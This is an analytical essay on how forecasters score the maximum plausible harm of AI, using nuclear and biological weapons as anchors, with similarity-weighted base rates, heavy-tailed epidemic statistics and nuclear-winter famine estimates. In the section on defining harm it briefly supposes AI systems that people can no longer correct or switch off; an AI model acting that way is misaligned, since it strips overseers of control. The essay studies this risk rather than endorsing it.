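# Scoring AI's Maximum Plausible Harm Against Nuclear and Biological Weapons

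## What a destructive ceiling is and why forecasters score it

The destructive ceiling of a technology is the greatest harm it could plausibly cause in one event or one connected chain of events, however unlikely. Forecasters who compare artificial intelligence (AI) with older technologies score, or "code", each technology on a set of attributes. The ceiling is one of these, and others might be the cost of building the technology or the number of countries able to make it. Forecasters use the scores to decide which past technologies count most when they estimate how often something like AI ended in catastrophe. They also use the scores this way for questions about restraint, which is when those able to build, hold or use a technology decide not to, or do so only within limits.

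The ceiling is one of the easier scores to give for many technologies, but it is contested for AI because informed people put the worst case anywhere from a bad industrial accident to human extinction. Forecasters can use the scores for nuclear and biological weapons as reference points when they score AI.

### From counting cases to weighting them

A driver who parks on the street and is deciding whether to buy theft insurance needs to know how likely it is that someone will steal his car in the coming year. He can look up last year's records for cars of the same type in the same neighbourhood. If thieves took 20 of 1,000 cars, he can estimate the chance at 2%. The 1,000 cars are his reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting frequency. The 2% is the base rate, the frequency of the outcome in the reference class.

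Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, use the driver as an easy case and a patient as a harder one. The patient asks her physician how often an operation succeeds. The physician hesitates because the people in the records differ from her in age, weight and blood pressure, and because different surgeons operated on them in different hospitals. If he counts only the patients who match her exactly, he may have none left, but if he counts everyone, most of the evidence comes from people unlike her. His answer therefore depends on how closely he requires past cases to match hers.

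A forecaster has few past cases for a new technology and can put it in several reference classes. AI could be grouped with weapons of mass destruction, with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, or with inventions that frightened people and turned out harmless. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried a wide range of classes for AI that surpasses humans, from the effect of intelligent species on other animals to product recalls, and got starting probabilities of human extinction by 2070 that ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Critics call the resulting argument "reference-class tennis" because each side answers the other's class with its own favourite. Freitas-Groff finds this criticism informative but not fatal, since some classes are more plausible than others and the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. That is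 fair, but the forecaster still has to pick classes or weight whole classes by intuition.

Scoring technologies on attributes shows how similar they are, and in what respects, rather than just sorting them into categories. The practice predates the debate over AI. *The nature of technological hazard* (Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic, 1983) describes each hazard with a profile of numerical physical, biological and social descriptors. Once every technology has such a profile, a forecaster can keep all the past cases and give more weight to the more similar ones.

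People do this without any formula. A homeowner who wants to know what her house would fetch looks at what other houses sold for and pays most attention to the ones like hers; the example comes from an earlier paper by the same three economists, *Empirical Similarity* (2006). In a method called structured analogies, which *Déjà vu* (2019), a paper on time-series forecasting, describes in passing, a facilitator averages the outcomes of comparable past cases according to their likeness to the target. Written out, the calculation is:

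p = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here y is 1 if the outcome occurred in a past case and 0 if it did not. The similarity weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much that case counts, based on how close its scores are to those of the new case. The formula divides the total weight of the cases where the outcome occurred by the total weight of all the cases.

In a hypothetical example with three past technologies, the outcome is whether governments restrained each one. They restrained technology A, which has a very high ceiling, but not B, which has a middling ceiling, or C, which has a low one.

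| Past technology | Restraint? (y) | Weight if the new technology's ceiling is high | Weight if the new technology's ceiling is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weighted base rate | | 0.8 / 1.5 = 53% | 0.2 / 1.5 = 13% |

An unweighted count gives one in three. Both columns use the same history for A, B and C, so the entire drop from 53% to 13% comes from rescoring one attribute of the new technology.

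Gilboa and colleagues point out that the older methods are special cases of this formula. It gives the plain frequency when every past case has the same weight, and the frequency among exact matches when those have weight 1 and all other cases have weight 0.

The weights come from the distances between cases. To calculate the distance between two cases, the forecaster squares the gap between their scores on each attribute, multiplies the square by a number for how much that attribute matters, adds the results and takes the square root. A distance of d gives a weight of e^(−d), which is 1 for cases with identical scores, about 0.37 at a distance of 1 and about 0.14 at a distance of 2. (In the earlier paper, Gilboa and colleagues also mention 1/(1 + d), which falls more slowly.) They would choose the numbers for the attributes by predicting each past case from all the others and keeping the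 set that gives the smallest errors. This makes sense with thousands of patients, but with a dozen technologies many sets of numbers would fit about equally well. The forecaster would still have to use judgement to choose among them, though a critic could see and dispute each number.

A regression does the same job by fitting an equation that uses the attributes as covariates, which are variables that help to explain why outcomes differ between cases. The forecaster enters the new technology's scores into the equation to get a probability.

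Which of the two works better depends on the material. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) found that a similarity-based method forecast film revenues better than regression models did. In a separate study of private-equity investments, they found that a reference class of analogies did better than a few analogies the decision maker happened to know. The second result is a reason not to reason about AI from the atomic bomb alone. However, film studios have many past releases with known revenues, and nobody has a comparable record for dangerous technologies.

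The weighted average can never leave the range of past outcomes. Gilboa and colleagues imagine an event that occurred 10% of the time when some attribute stood at 1, 20% of the time at 2, 30% at 3 and 40% at 4. The obvious guess at 5 is 50%, and a regression would extrapolate to it, but the weighted average cannot go above 40%. No technology has yet killed a tenth of humanity in one event, so on that question every past outcome y is 0 and the weighted average is 0 whatever the weights. A regression doesn't help here either, because it has no positive cases to fit. Whether governments will restrain a technology is a more tractable question, because they restrained some past technologies and left others alone.

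The cases also have to be causally independent. One patient's operation has little effect on the next patient's, but each war shapes the next, and Gilboa and colleagues say they know of no satisfying way to assign an objective probability to a war. Restraint looks more like war than surgery in this respect, because diplomats negotiating over a new weapon know the earlier treaties.

### Three quantities that people mistake for the ceiling

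The probability of harm is the chance that a harm of a given size occurs within some period. Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each weighted by its probability. Realised harm is the worst harm the technology has caused so far. All three can be low while the destructive ceiling is very high.

Nuclear weapons are the standard illustration of a destructive ceiling. The bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 killed between about 100,000 and slightly over 200,000 people, by the usual estimates, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. A war between the United States and Russia with today's arsenals could plausibly kill a thousand times as many. That larger toll is the ceiling, and it stays the same even when hardly anyone expects a war. A hotline between capitals or calmer leaders would reduce the probability of war, and therefore the expected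 harm, but lowering the ceiling would require dismantling a great many warheads.

Civil nuclear power is a similar example, with estimated odds. *Rating the Risks*, a study of how experts and members of the public judge thirty activities and technologies, cites an official estimate that the "maximum credible" reactor accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths under the worst combination of weather and population density. With 100 reactors running, the odds against an accident of that size in a given year were about 2,000,000 to 1. The expected toll from such an accident is therefore about one death every 600 years. A forecaster who scored "danger" without specifying whether she meant the maximum or the expected toll could defend either a score in the thousands or one near zero.

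The people in the study did something close to this. Experts' ratings of risk followed yearly deaths so closely that the researchers took the experts to mean yearly deaths by the word "risk". Two of the three lay groups ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item of all. They were not simply overestimating deaths in a normal year. Almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter gave answers that implied 100,000 or more. The researchers concluded that this potential for disaster explained much or all of the gap between the perceived risk of nuclear power and its death rate. Part of the quarrel between experts and public was thus about which quantity to look at, and part was a plain disagreement about the ceiling, by a factor of thirty or more. (The official figure also left out deaths that came later, so the two sides may not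 have been counting the same thing.)

In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) used regression to reanalyze a classic set of such ratings. Expected mortality and catastrophic potential each significantly affected how risky people thought a technology was, which is a reason to keep them as separate covariates. The regression explains only opinion, though, and showing that the ceiling predicts what governments do or what disasters follow would take different data.

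### Why AI's ceiling is hard to score

An engineer can map the valley that a failed dam would flood and count the people who live there. For an accidental airliner crash, the count is the people on board and those where the plane comes down. Both figures are somewhat uncertain, but not by enough for anyone to argue that a burst dam could end civilisation.

With AI people do argue about exactly that. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a single sentence. It holds that reducing the risk of extinction from AI ought to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind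 and Anthropic. It also notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The sentence puts extinction within AI's ceiling and gives no probability for it. (In the same release Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, called for the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb existed. If policymakers listen, the nuclear case will have influenced the AI case, and the two will no longer be independent.)

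By contrast, "AI as Normal Technology", an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and whose downsides will probably resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. The essay presents this as the median outcome, so someone could accept its forecast and still hold that the worst plausible case is far worse. But it also argues that superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is an incoherent idea. That claim does bear on the ceiling, because it would rule out some of the routes to extinction.

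The choice between these views greatly changes how much the nuclear case counts in a forecast about AI. Suppose a forecaster scores only the ceiling, one point for each power of ten in deaths, and uses the e^(−d) rule. For illustration, nuclear weapons score 9, or a billion deaths. If AI's ceiling is extinction, it scores about 10, and the nuclear case enters the average with a weight of 0.37, so the forecaster would learn about AI mostly from nuclear weapons. If the ceiling is an accident that kills a thousand people, AI scores 3 and the weight drops to about 0.0025, roughly 150 times less, so the nuclear case would hardly affect the forecast.

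A forecaster who wants a score that others can check has to work in order. She first defines the score by deciding which harms count, when a chain of events counts as one event, and how broadly to read "plausibly". She scores nuclear and biological weapons next, to serve as anchors for AI, which is harder to score. She then scores AI on its record, the access it gives to other weapons, and what it might do on its own, and compares the result with surveys in which experts rate AI beside nuclear war and pandemics. Before using the score, she checks that she hasn't built into it the conclusion she means to draw from it. She can then use it to estimate one base rate for catastrophe and another for restraint.

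## Defining the score: which harm, which event, which maximum

Two coders can agree on every fact about a technology and still give it different maximum-harm scores. One may count only deaths from an explosion while the other adds cancers over the next thirty years, or one may consider accidents while the other considers sabotage. A coder who settles these points after seeing the numbers can also choose, without quite meaning to, the rules that give the score she expected, so she should settle them all beforehand.

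### The harm

Most comparisons of hazards count deaths. *A Risk Comparison* (Coppola and Hall, 1981), a report for the US nuclear regulator, compared natural and man-made hazards using only fatalities. Deaths are a practical measure because estimates exist for almost every large disaster, whereas injuries, lost homes and lost income must be converted to a common unit before anyone can add them up.

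Share of humanity killed is a fairer measure than number of deaths when comparing events centuries apart. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) gives the example of the Antonine plague, which killed about 7.5 million people between 165 and 180 CE. That was 3.7% of everyone alive, equivalent to about 283 million people today. The Black Death far exceeds a threshold of a tenth of humanity but falls well short of 800 million deaths, since by common estimates it killed 75 to 200 million of perhaps 400 million people. The choice of measure matters less for technologies since 1945, because the world's population has grown only a little more than threefold in that time.

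The alternative of asking only whether the technology might cause extinction would make a poor scale, though many people worry about that outcome most. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that human extinction would take events that are either entirely unprecedented or historically very improbable, which brings deep uncertainty. Nearly every past technology would get a "no", so the score would hardly distinguish one from another.

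This reference uses a lower bar, the catastrophe threshold T. An event counts as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 10% of humanity, about 800 million people today. The Second World War, which killed 3% or 4%, falls below T. The 10% figure is a convention, and 5% or 20% would be just as easy to defend, so a coder should report the score itself as well as whether it reaches T.

Counting only deaths misses a harm that matters a great deal for AI, the lasting loss of human control. IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* sorts risks by intensity, reach and duration, and one of its examples is a totalitarian regime that controls the whole world. Such a regime could keep almost everyone alive, and so could AI systems that people were no longer able to correct or switch off. A coder could convert this harm into an equivalent number of deaths, but there is no agreed rate, and whatever rate she chose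 would by itself determine AI's score. It is better to record loss of control as a separate yes-or-no mark. A National Academies list of risk attributes, which draws on Hohenemser and colleagues among others, offers a precedent, with separate entries for the number of people affected, the severity of the effect and whether anyone can reverse it.

### The scale

The score is the base-10 logarithm of the number of deaths. A thousand deaths (10^3), the toll of a terrible industrial accident, score 3. A million (10^6), the toll of a large war or famine, score 6. A billion (10^9), an eighth of humanity, score 9. T scores 8.9, and the death of everyone alive scores 9.9.

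On a linear scale from 0 to 10, with 10 for the death of everyone, a million deaths would score about 0.001 and a thousand about 0.000001. Dams, airliners, reactors and chemical plants would all round to zero, and the score would separate only the two or three worst technologies from everything else. Powers of ten also suit these estimates because people tend to get them wrong by a factor, not by a fixed number of deaths. An error of a factor of two changes the score by 0.3 points, whether the true toll is a thousand or a billion.

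There is also a mathematical reason to score harm by the logarithm of deaths. Epidemics grow by multiplication, and Taleb (2020) shows in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that the death toll can therefore vary so widely that it has no meaningful average, even when very high growth rates are very rare. Taking logarithms undoes the multiplication. If the chance of more than x deaths is (L/x)^α, where L is the smallest toll in the data, then the chance that the toll exceeds L by more than s powers of ten is 10^(−αs). This chance falls fast enough as s grows that the logarithm of the toll has a finite average for any positive α.

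The objection to scoring harm in powers of ten is that it shrinks the differences that matter most morally. One death and ten deaths are one point apart, but one billion and eight billion are only 0.9 apart, and the death of 99% of humanity scores almost the same as extinction. I don't think anything settles this in favour of logarithms for ranking how bad outcomes are.

The score measures only how alike two technologies are. Someone who cares about extinction above all can give extinction a separate mark.

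### One event or a slow accumulation

Motor vehicles kill more than a million people a year. At that rate they kill more than 50 million in fifty years, a toll of the same order as that of the Second World War. Yet no single crash kills more than a few hundred. In *Managing Technological Hazards*, Kates, one of the three researchers behind the 1983 hazard profiles, treats these as different kinds of danger. He lists five marks of an extremely hazardous technology:

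- a design intended to kill living things, as with pesticides
- materials that act late and stay potent for a long time, such as asbestos
- the potential for catastrophe, as with jumbo jets
- a persistent, everyday capacity for harm, as with motor vehicles
- a capacity for damage of global extent, as with acid rain, which nobody had yet quantified

The example for catastrophe is a jumbo jet, which holds a few hundred people, so a coder who borrowed the label "catastrophic" without a number would put an airliner in the same class as a nuclear war. Hohenemser and colleagues instead wanted an orderly way to decide which hazards society should manage first. Their pilot experiments suggested that the full profile captured much of what worries lay people about a hazard.

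In *What makes risk acceptable*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated a 1978 study in which lay people rated thirty activities and technologies on nine seven-point scales. The scale for catastrophic potential runs from risks that kill people one at a time (1) to risks that kill large numbers at once (7). The researchers recruited 83 Americans online and found that the ranking of perceived risks had barely changed in almost forty years. But the catastrophic potential ratings make a poor ceiling score, because the scale measures the pattern of deaths and stops at "large numbers", so an airliner and a hydrogen bomb could both get a 7. The original study also found that catastrophic potential correlated with dread, the gut feeling that a risk is terrible, so it is hard to tell whether a high rating reflects the number of deaths or dread.

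*Rating the Risks* came closer to a number. Its researchers multiplied each person's estimate of deaths in an average year by that person's estimate of how much worse a disastrous year would be. This produced the lay figures of 100,000 or more deaths for nuclear power. Those figures are tolls for a whole year, though, and an error in either estimate carries through to the product.

The dispute is partly about where AI belongs between the airliner and the motor car. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today’s AI Threat* objects to the 2023 extinction statement's comparison of AI with nuclear war. It argues that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack risks repeating the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. It proposes a comparison with nuclear winter instead, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests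 fail far from the fighting. On this view, AI disrupts global systems through complex and uncertain chains of effects, and has already begun to do so through disinformation, polarising algorithms and synthetic media.

The argument is a good reason to count indirect deaths. A coder who counted only deaths from blast and fire would miss the famine, and would probably also miss most of the harm from an AI failure in power grids or finance. But the famine in a nuclear winter follows from one datable event, the war, and would not happen without it. Disinformation comes from thousands of unconnected sources, and stopping any one of them would leave the rest in place. Most of the essay's examples are accumulations of this kind rather than a connected chain of events like nuclear winter.

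Under a workable test, later deaths belong to the same chain if they would not have happened without the first event. The test is harder to apply when people could have broken the chain but failed to, such as when other countries could have relieved a famine. Kates cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who identified high-hazard technologies partly by tight coupling, meaning that the failure of one component starts a process that nobody can stop. Counting only unstoppable chains would exclude most pandemics, so the coder should also count chains that people would plausibly fail to stop. She also needs a time limit. Ten years is long enough to include a famine or several waves of disease and short enough that historians could still trace the deaths to their cause.

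Harm that accumulates should have its own column. UNDRR's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a United Nations review of hazards that can grow into global catastrophes, makes a similar distinction. It lists nuclear winter and deadly pandemics as hazards but treats AI as a transformative process. If societies handed one decision after another to AI over thirty years and then found that they could not take them back, the harm would have no identifiable first event. The score for loss of control should cover such gradual routes, or the definition would accidentally exclude one of the main worries about AI.

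### Three ways to define the maximum

The physical limit is the easiest maximum to defend. For a dam, it is everyone in the valley below, which is useful to know. But for anything that can spread across the world, the limit is everyone alive, so engineered pathogens and AI would both score 9.9 by default. Computer viruses would too, if the scorer made generous assumptions about what they could disable.

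Engineers more often use the worst credible accident, as in the Reactor Safety Study, the official US analysis behind the figure of 3,300 prompt deaths. This method produces a specific sequence of events that critics can challenge step by step. Its weakness is that "credible" often has no stated threshold. An analyst can always add one more piece of bad luck, and stops when the next one seems too improbable. The Reactor Safety Study did give probabilities. According to Lathrop (1981), in *Evaluating Technological Risk*, it expressed risk as a curve that shows the probability of an accident killing at least a given number of people.

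With such a curve, a coder can replace "credible" with a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile, the toll that only one event in a hundred exceeds. She must also define an event, because the worst of a hundred reactor faults is much milder than the worst of a hundred meltdowns. And she needs enough data to estimate the far end of the curve, which is difficult for epidemics and wars.

### Why the worst case on record is too low

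Cirillo and Taleb collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than a thousand people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million, because a few enormous epidemics account for most of the deaths. They conclude that the tolls are heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of very large events falls slowly, as a power of their size:

P(X ≥ x) is proportional to x^(−1/ξ)

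Here X is the death toll and ξ (xi) measures how heavy the tail is. The estimated ξ is 1.62, so at high death tolls, an epidemic that kills ten times as many people is still about a quarter as likely. When ξ is above 1, the formula gives an infinite average death toll, because death tolls rise faster than their probabilities fall.

An infinite average is impossible here, because no epidemic can kill more people than there are, which was 7.7 billion in 2020. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the real tolls onto a scale that has no upper limit. They fit the heavy tail on that scale and then convert the results back. For a real toll y, a smallest toll L and an upper bound H, the stretched toll is:

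z = L − H × ln((H − y) / (H − L))

If L is small enough to ignore, the formula turns a toll of 150 million, about the largest on record, into 151.5 million. It turns half the world's population into 5.3 billion, and 7.6 billion into more than 33 billion. The formula substantially changes only tolls far larger than any in the data, so the historical record cannot show where the limit lies. The bound has to come from another source, in this case a count of the people alive.

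The same method corrects the average. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the recorded mean is 13.9 million deaths, but the mean of the fitted distribution is 20.1 million. Cirillo and Taleb first developed the method for war deaths, which they describe as similarly erratic.

The recorded maximum is a worse guide than the recorded average. If epidemics are independent and their pattern doesn't change, the next one has a 1 in 73 chance of being the largest so far. The fitted values imply that a new record epidemic would have about a 65% chance of killing at least twice as many people as the old record, and about a 23% chance of killing at least ten times as many. Records for human height, by contrast, are broken by a centimetre or two. The epidemic record covers 2,500 years, while nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945 and capable AI for only a few years, so the harm they have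 done so far is an even poorer guide to the most they could do.

Heavy tails also make quantiles unstable. With the fitted values, the 99th percentile for epidemics is about 220 million deaths and the 99.9th is about 5.4 billion. Defining the ceiling as the 99.9th percentile instead of the 99th therefore moves it from below T to far above it. Lowering ξ by one standard error, to 1.10, with the other parameters fixed, reduces the 99.9th percentile to about 640 million, which is below T again. Only 25 of the 72 epidemics were large enough to enter the fit.

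Some statisticians doubt that the tail is heavy. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a heavy-tailed distribution may fit them, but that distributions without a heavy tail could fit equally well. If he is right, the percentiles above are too uncertain to use. The recorded maximum would still understate the ceiling, by an amount nobody could estimate, because the worst case so far is seldom the worst possible.

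There is no list of 72 AI catastrophes to fit, so the most practical maximum is a version of the worst credible case in which "credible" has a stated meaning. The coder writes out a causal pathway to the harm and cites published specialist work to support each step. She sets no minimum probability for the pathway as a whole, because the maximum includes unlikely outcomes. Where specialists dispute a step, she scores the technology with and without it and reports both scores. Sceptics will object that individually possible steps can add up to something absurd. Reporting the lower score partly addresses this objection, but a separate estimate of probability is needed to address the rest.

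### Deliberate use and future versions

The deadliest aviation accident, the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets on Tenerife, killed 583 people. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000. An airliner scores 2.8 if only accidents count and 3.5 if attacks count too.

The rule matters far more for weapons. If deliberate use did not count, the nuclear score would rest on accidental detonations and mistaken launches, and the biological weapons score on laboratory leaks. Neither score would then serve as an anchor for the harm people fear from these weapons. Deliberate use must therefore count for weapons, and so for AI and civilian technologies as well. The drawback is that almost any tool can help someone misuse another one, so the coder should note when the harm comes through a second technology.

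The score also depends on the date chosen. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, asked whether the risks from AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change were likely to change in the next decade. People can inspect what exists today, but an AI score based only on that could be out of date within months. Scoring any possible future version is too permissive, because someone can imagine a version of almost anything that kills everyone. The worst mistake is to mix the two approaches by comparing today's warheads with the AI of 2060. A ten-year horizon for every technology is a reasonable compromise, provided that the coder records the start date.

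### A complete scoring definition

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Harm | Deaths as a share of everyone alive, converted to a population of 8 billion |
| Scale | The power of ten of that number, to one decimal place |
| Catastrophe threshold (T) | 10% of humanity, or 800 million deaths, which scores 8.9 |
| Event | All deaths within ten years that would not have happened without the first event |
| Maximum | The worst outcome with a written causal pathway and published support for each step, scored without and with the disputed steps |
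| Intent | Accidents and deliberate use both count |
| Version | What exists on the scoring date or could plausibly exist within ten years of it |
| Loss of control | A separate yes-or-no mark for any plausible route, sudden or gradual, to a lasting loss of human control |
| Accumulated harm | A separate column, outside the ceiling |

In the dispute over nuclear power, the official maximum of 3,300 deaths scores 3.5, and a lay estimate of 100,000 scores 5.0. A coder could not just copy the official figure, because it describes an accident and leaves out later deaths, while her definition includes sabotage and a ten-year window. She would have to look for a documented pathway to a larger toll. But to reach T, that pathway would have to cause 8,000 times as many deaths as the lay estimate.

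## Scoring nuclear and biological weapons first

Nuclear and biological weapons are the usual anchors for scoring AI because people already compare AI with both and specialists have spent decades estimating how many people each could kill. But the maximum death tolls a coder can defend still differ by a factor of about 15 for nuclear weapons and nearly 2,000 for biological weapons, so each anchor needs a range as well as a score.

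### Deaths from nuclear explosions

The two atomic bombs dropped in 1945 killed between about 100,000 and slightly over 200,000 people, out of a world population of about 2.3 billion. The same share of today's population would be roughly 350,000 to 730,000 people, so the realised harm of nuclear weapons scores 5.5 to 5.9. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that publishes their count, estimates that about 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft.

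In 2022, climate, crop and fishery modellers led from Rutgers University published death estimates for six possible nuclear wars. In the largest, 4,400 warheads strike the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. That is slightly more than all the warheads deployed today, and less than half of the military stockpiles. Each warhead has a yield of 100 kilotons of TNT, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. The explosions alone kill 360 million people. The modellers used 2010 data for countries with 6.7 billion inhabitants. Scaled to a world of 8 billion, the toll is about 430 million deaths, which scores 8.6.

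This part of the estimate is based on tested physics. Governments have exploded more than 2,000 nuclear devices and measured the blast and heat, and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what both do to a city. The main uncertainties are how many warheads the two sides would fire and which targets they would choose. If anything, 8.6 is low, because it leaves out deaths from radioactive fallout and from the loss of hospitals, fuel and food supplies.

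### How famine entered the nuclear score

For almost forty years, estimates of a nuclear war's toll mostly covered people near the explosions or downwind of them. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes how this changed in the early 1980s, when several scientists modelled the smoke from burning cities. They reasoned that firestorms would carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would absorb sunlight and heat the air around it, which would keep it aloft for years. This would cause a nuclear winter, and harvests would fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

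A coder who consulted every available expert in 1975 would have had little reason to count famine in countries that no missile had hit. By 1985 the same coder would have had to count it, even though nobody had built a new kind of weapon in the meantime. A ceiling score therefore depends on what specialists understand about a technology at the time, as well as on what the technology can do.

The estimate has kept changing since then. Large follow-up studies in the 1980s softened the most extreme predictions of freezing but upheld the general finding, as Ross recounts, and interest then faded with the end of the Cold War. In 2007 some of the same scientists applied better climate models to a much smaller war, in which India and Pakistan use 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons. They predicted average cooling of about 1.25 °C, far milder than the winter predicted in the 1980s for a superpower war. But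 the cooling would last longer than the older models implied, because those models had not properly captured how sunlight lifts the smoke.

In 2022, the Rutgers group extended the calculation to deaths. They used a climate model to calculate how 5 to 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would reduce sunlight, temperature and rain. At the worst point, cropland cooled by 1.5 °C with the least soot and by 14.8 °C with the most. They fed those changes into a crop model for maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and into a model of ocean fisheries. With 5 million tonnes of soot, the world's crops supplied 7% fewer calories over the first five years. With 150 million tonnes, the loss reached about 90% in the third and fourth years. They then calculated how many people in each country the remaining food could keep alive.

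| Weapons and yield | Soot (million tonnes) | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years | Score for the famine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 8.5 |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 9.0 |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 9.2 |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 9.4 |
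| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 9.5 |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 9.8 |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. In four of them, famine kills more than a tenth of humanity, the catastrophe threshold T, even though neither the United States nor Russia fires a weapon. In every row, famine from lost harvests kills many more people than the explosions do, nearly 15 times as many in the largest war.

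The famine figures depend heavily on what people do after the war. The modellers assumed that as many people as the food could support would get 1,911 kilocalories a day and everyone else would get nothing. No government would ration so efficiently, and dividing too little food more evenly could kill more people. But they also assumed that all international food trade stops and that farmers still feed half of the usual grain to animals. They left out hardier crops, greenhouses, and foods such as seaweed that need little light. In their most favourable calculation, there is enough food for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, provided people eat all the animal feed, waste nothing and share food equally across the world. Famine after the same war could therefore kill 2.5 billion people or almost nobody, depending on choices that climate models cannot predict.

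### The dispute over soot

The Rutgers group took the amount of soot in the stratosphere as given, and critics have mostly attacked that assumption. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two groups' models of such a war. Mills and colleagues (2014), from universities and a civilian research centre, predicted a global nuclear winter. Reisner and colleagues (2018), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the first nuclear weapons were designed, predicted much smaller effects and no nuclear winter.

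The two sides disagree mainly about how high the smoke would rise. Their estimates of the amount are similar. According to *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019), in Mother Jones, the earlier researchers expected up to 5 million tons of carbon from the 100 weapons, and the Los Alamos team expected about 4 million. Soot can stay in the stratosphere for years, but it falls out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The Los Alamos team simulated the fires themselves and concluded that too little soot would get high enough. In their simulations, significant cooling ended within five years and occurred mainly near the Arctic, far from most farmland.

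Critics replied that the simulated fires did not behave like the firestorms of the Second World War. They also objected that the fire model covered only 40 minutes, whereas smoke typically needs days of solar heating to climb into the stratosphere. The Los Alamos team then ran the model with far more fuel. This produced a firestorm with winds of nearly 180 metres per second, but still little of the simulated soot reached the stratosphere. The objection about the short run is the stronger one, because a 40-minute simulation cannot show how sunlight affects the smoke over the following week.

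*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, modelled the same war by simulating individual fire plumes and feeding the resulting soot into a global climate model. ZME Science reports that fires in dense cities cooled the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, much as the university groups had predicted, and that fires in suburbs had little or no effect. The likely result of a war therefore depends on which districts would burn, but the maximum plausible harm should be scored on fires in dense cities, because an attack on a city centre is clearly plausible.

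The Los Alamos team argued that large forest fires and volcanic eruptions support their finding of little cooling. The Rutgers group pointed to fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, whose smoke absorbed sunlight, rose high into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. But those fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot there, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest of the six wars. They confirm that the mechanism exists, but not how well it works on the scale of a war.

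Ross suspects that institutional interests influence scientists' findings on nuclear winter. He observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. He adds that nuclear winter is awkward for anyone who wants a credible threat to strike first, because a country that destroyed its enemy without suffering any retaliation could still starve. He grants that neither side is politically neutral and that many of the technical doubts are real. The Livermore result doesn't fit his pattern well, since a weapons laboratory found substantial cooling from fires in dense cities. It seems safer to judge each model by its assumptions than by where its authors work.

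The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by the US Congress. The committee did no modelling of its own, left out fallout and gave no death tolls. It traced the effects of a nuclear war from the explosions through to societies, and found the largest uncertainties near the start, in how cities burn and what they emit, and at the end, in how people respond. Uncertainty accumulates at each step, so the death toll is less certain than any one of them. The committee asked several modelling groups to run the same scenarios and compare results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. Ross expects a United Nations panel to publish its own study in 2027. Even Reisner, quoted in Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, describes the effect of a nuclear war on the climate as unresolved.

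The committee also thought that earlier researchers had assumed wars that were too large. Some had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, or the use of entire arsenals, when the use of about half is more likely. Its own large scenario has 2,000 warheads. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the main advice was to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes. That is good advice for estimating expected harm, but scoring a ceiling requires an extreme case that today's arsenals could produce, such as a war with 4,400 warheads.

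### The nuclear range

Nuclear weapons score 8.6 without the disputed soot and 9.8 with it. The higher score corresponds to about 6.4 billion deaths in a world of 8 billion. Adding the deaths from the explosions to those from the famine leaves it at 9.8.

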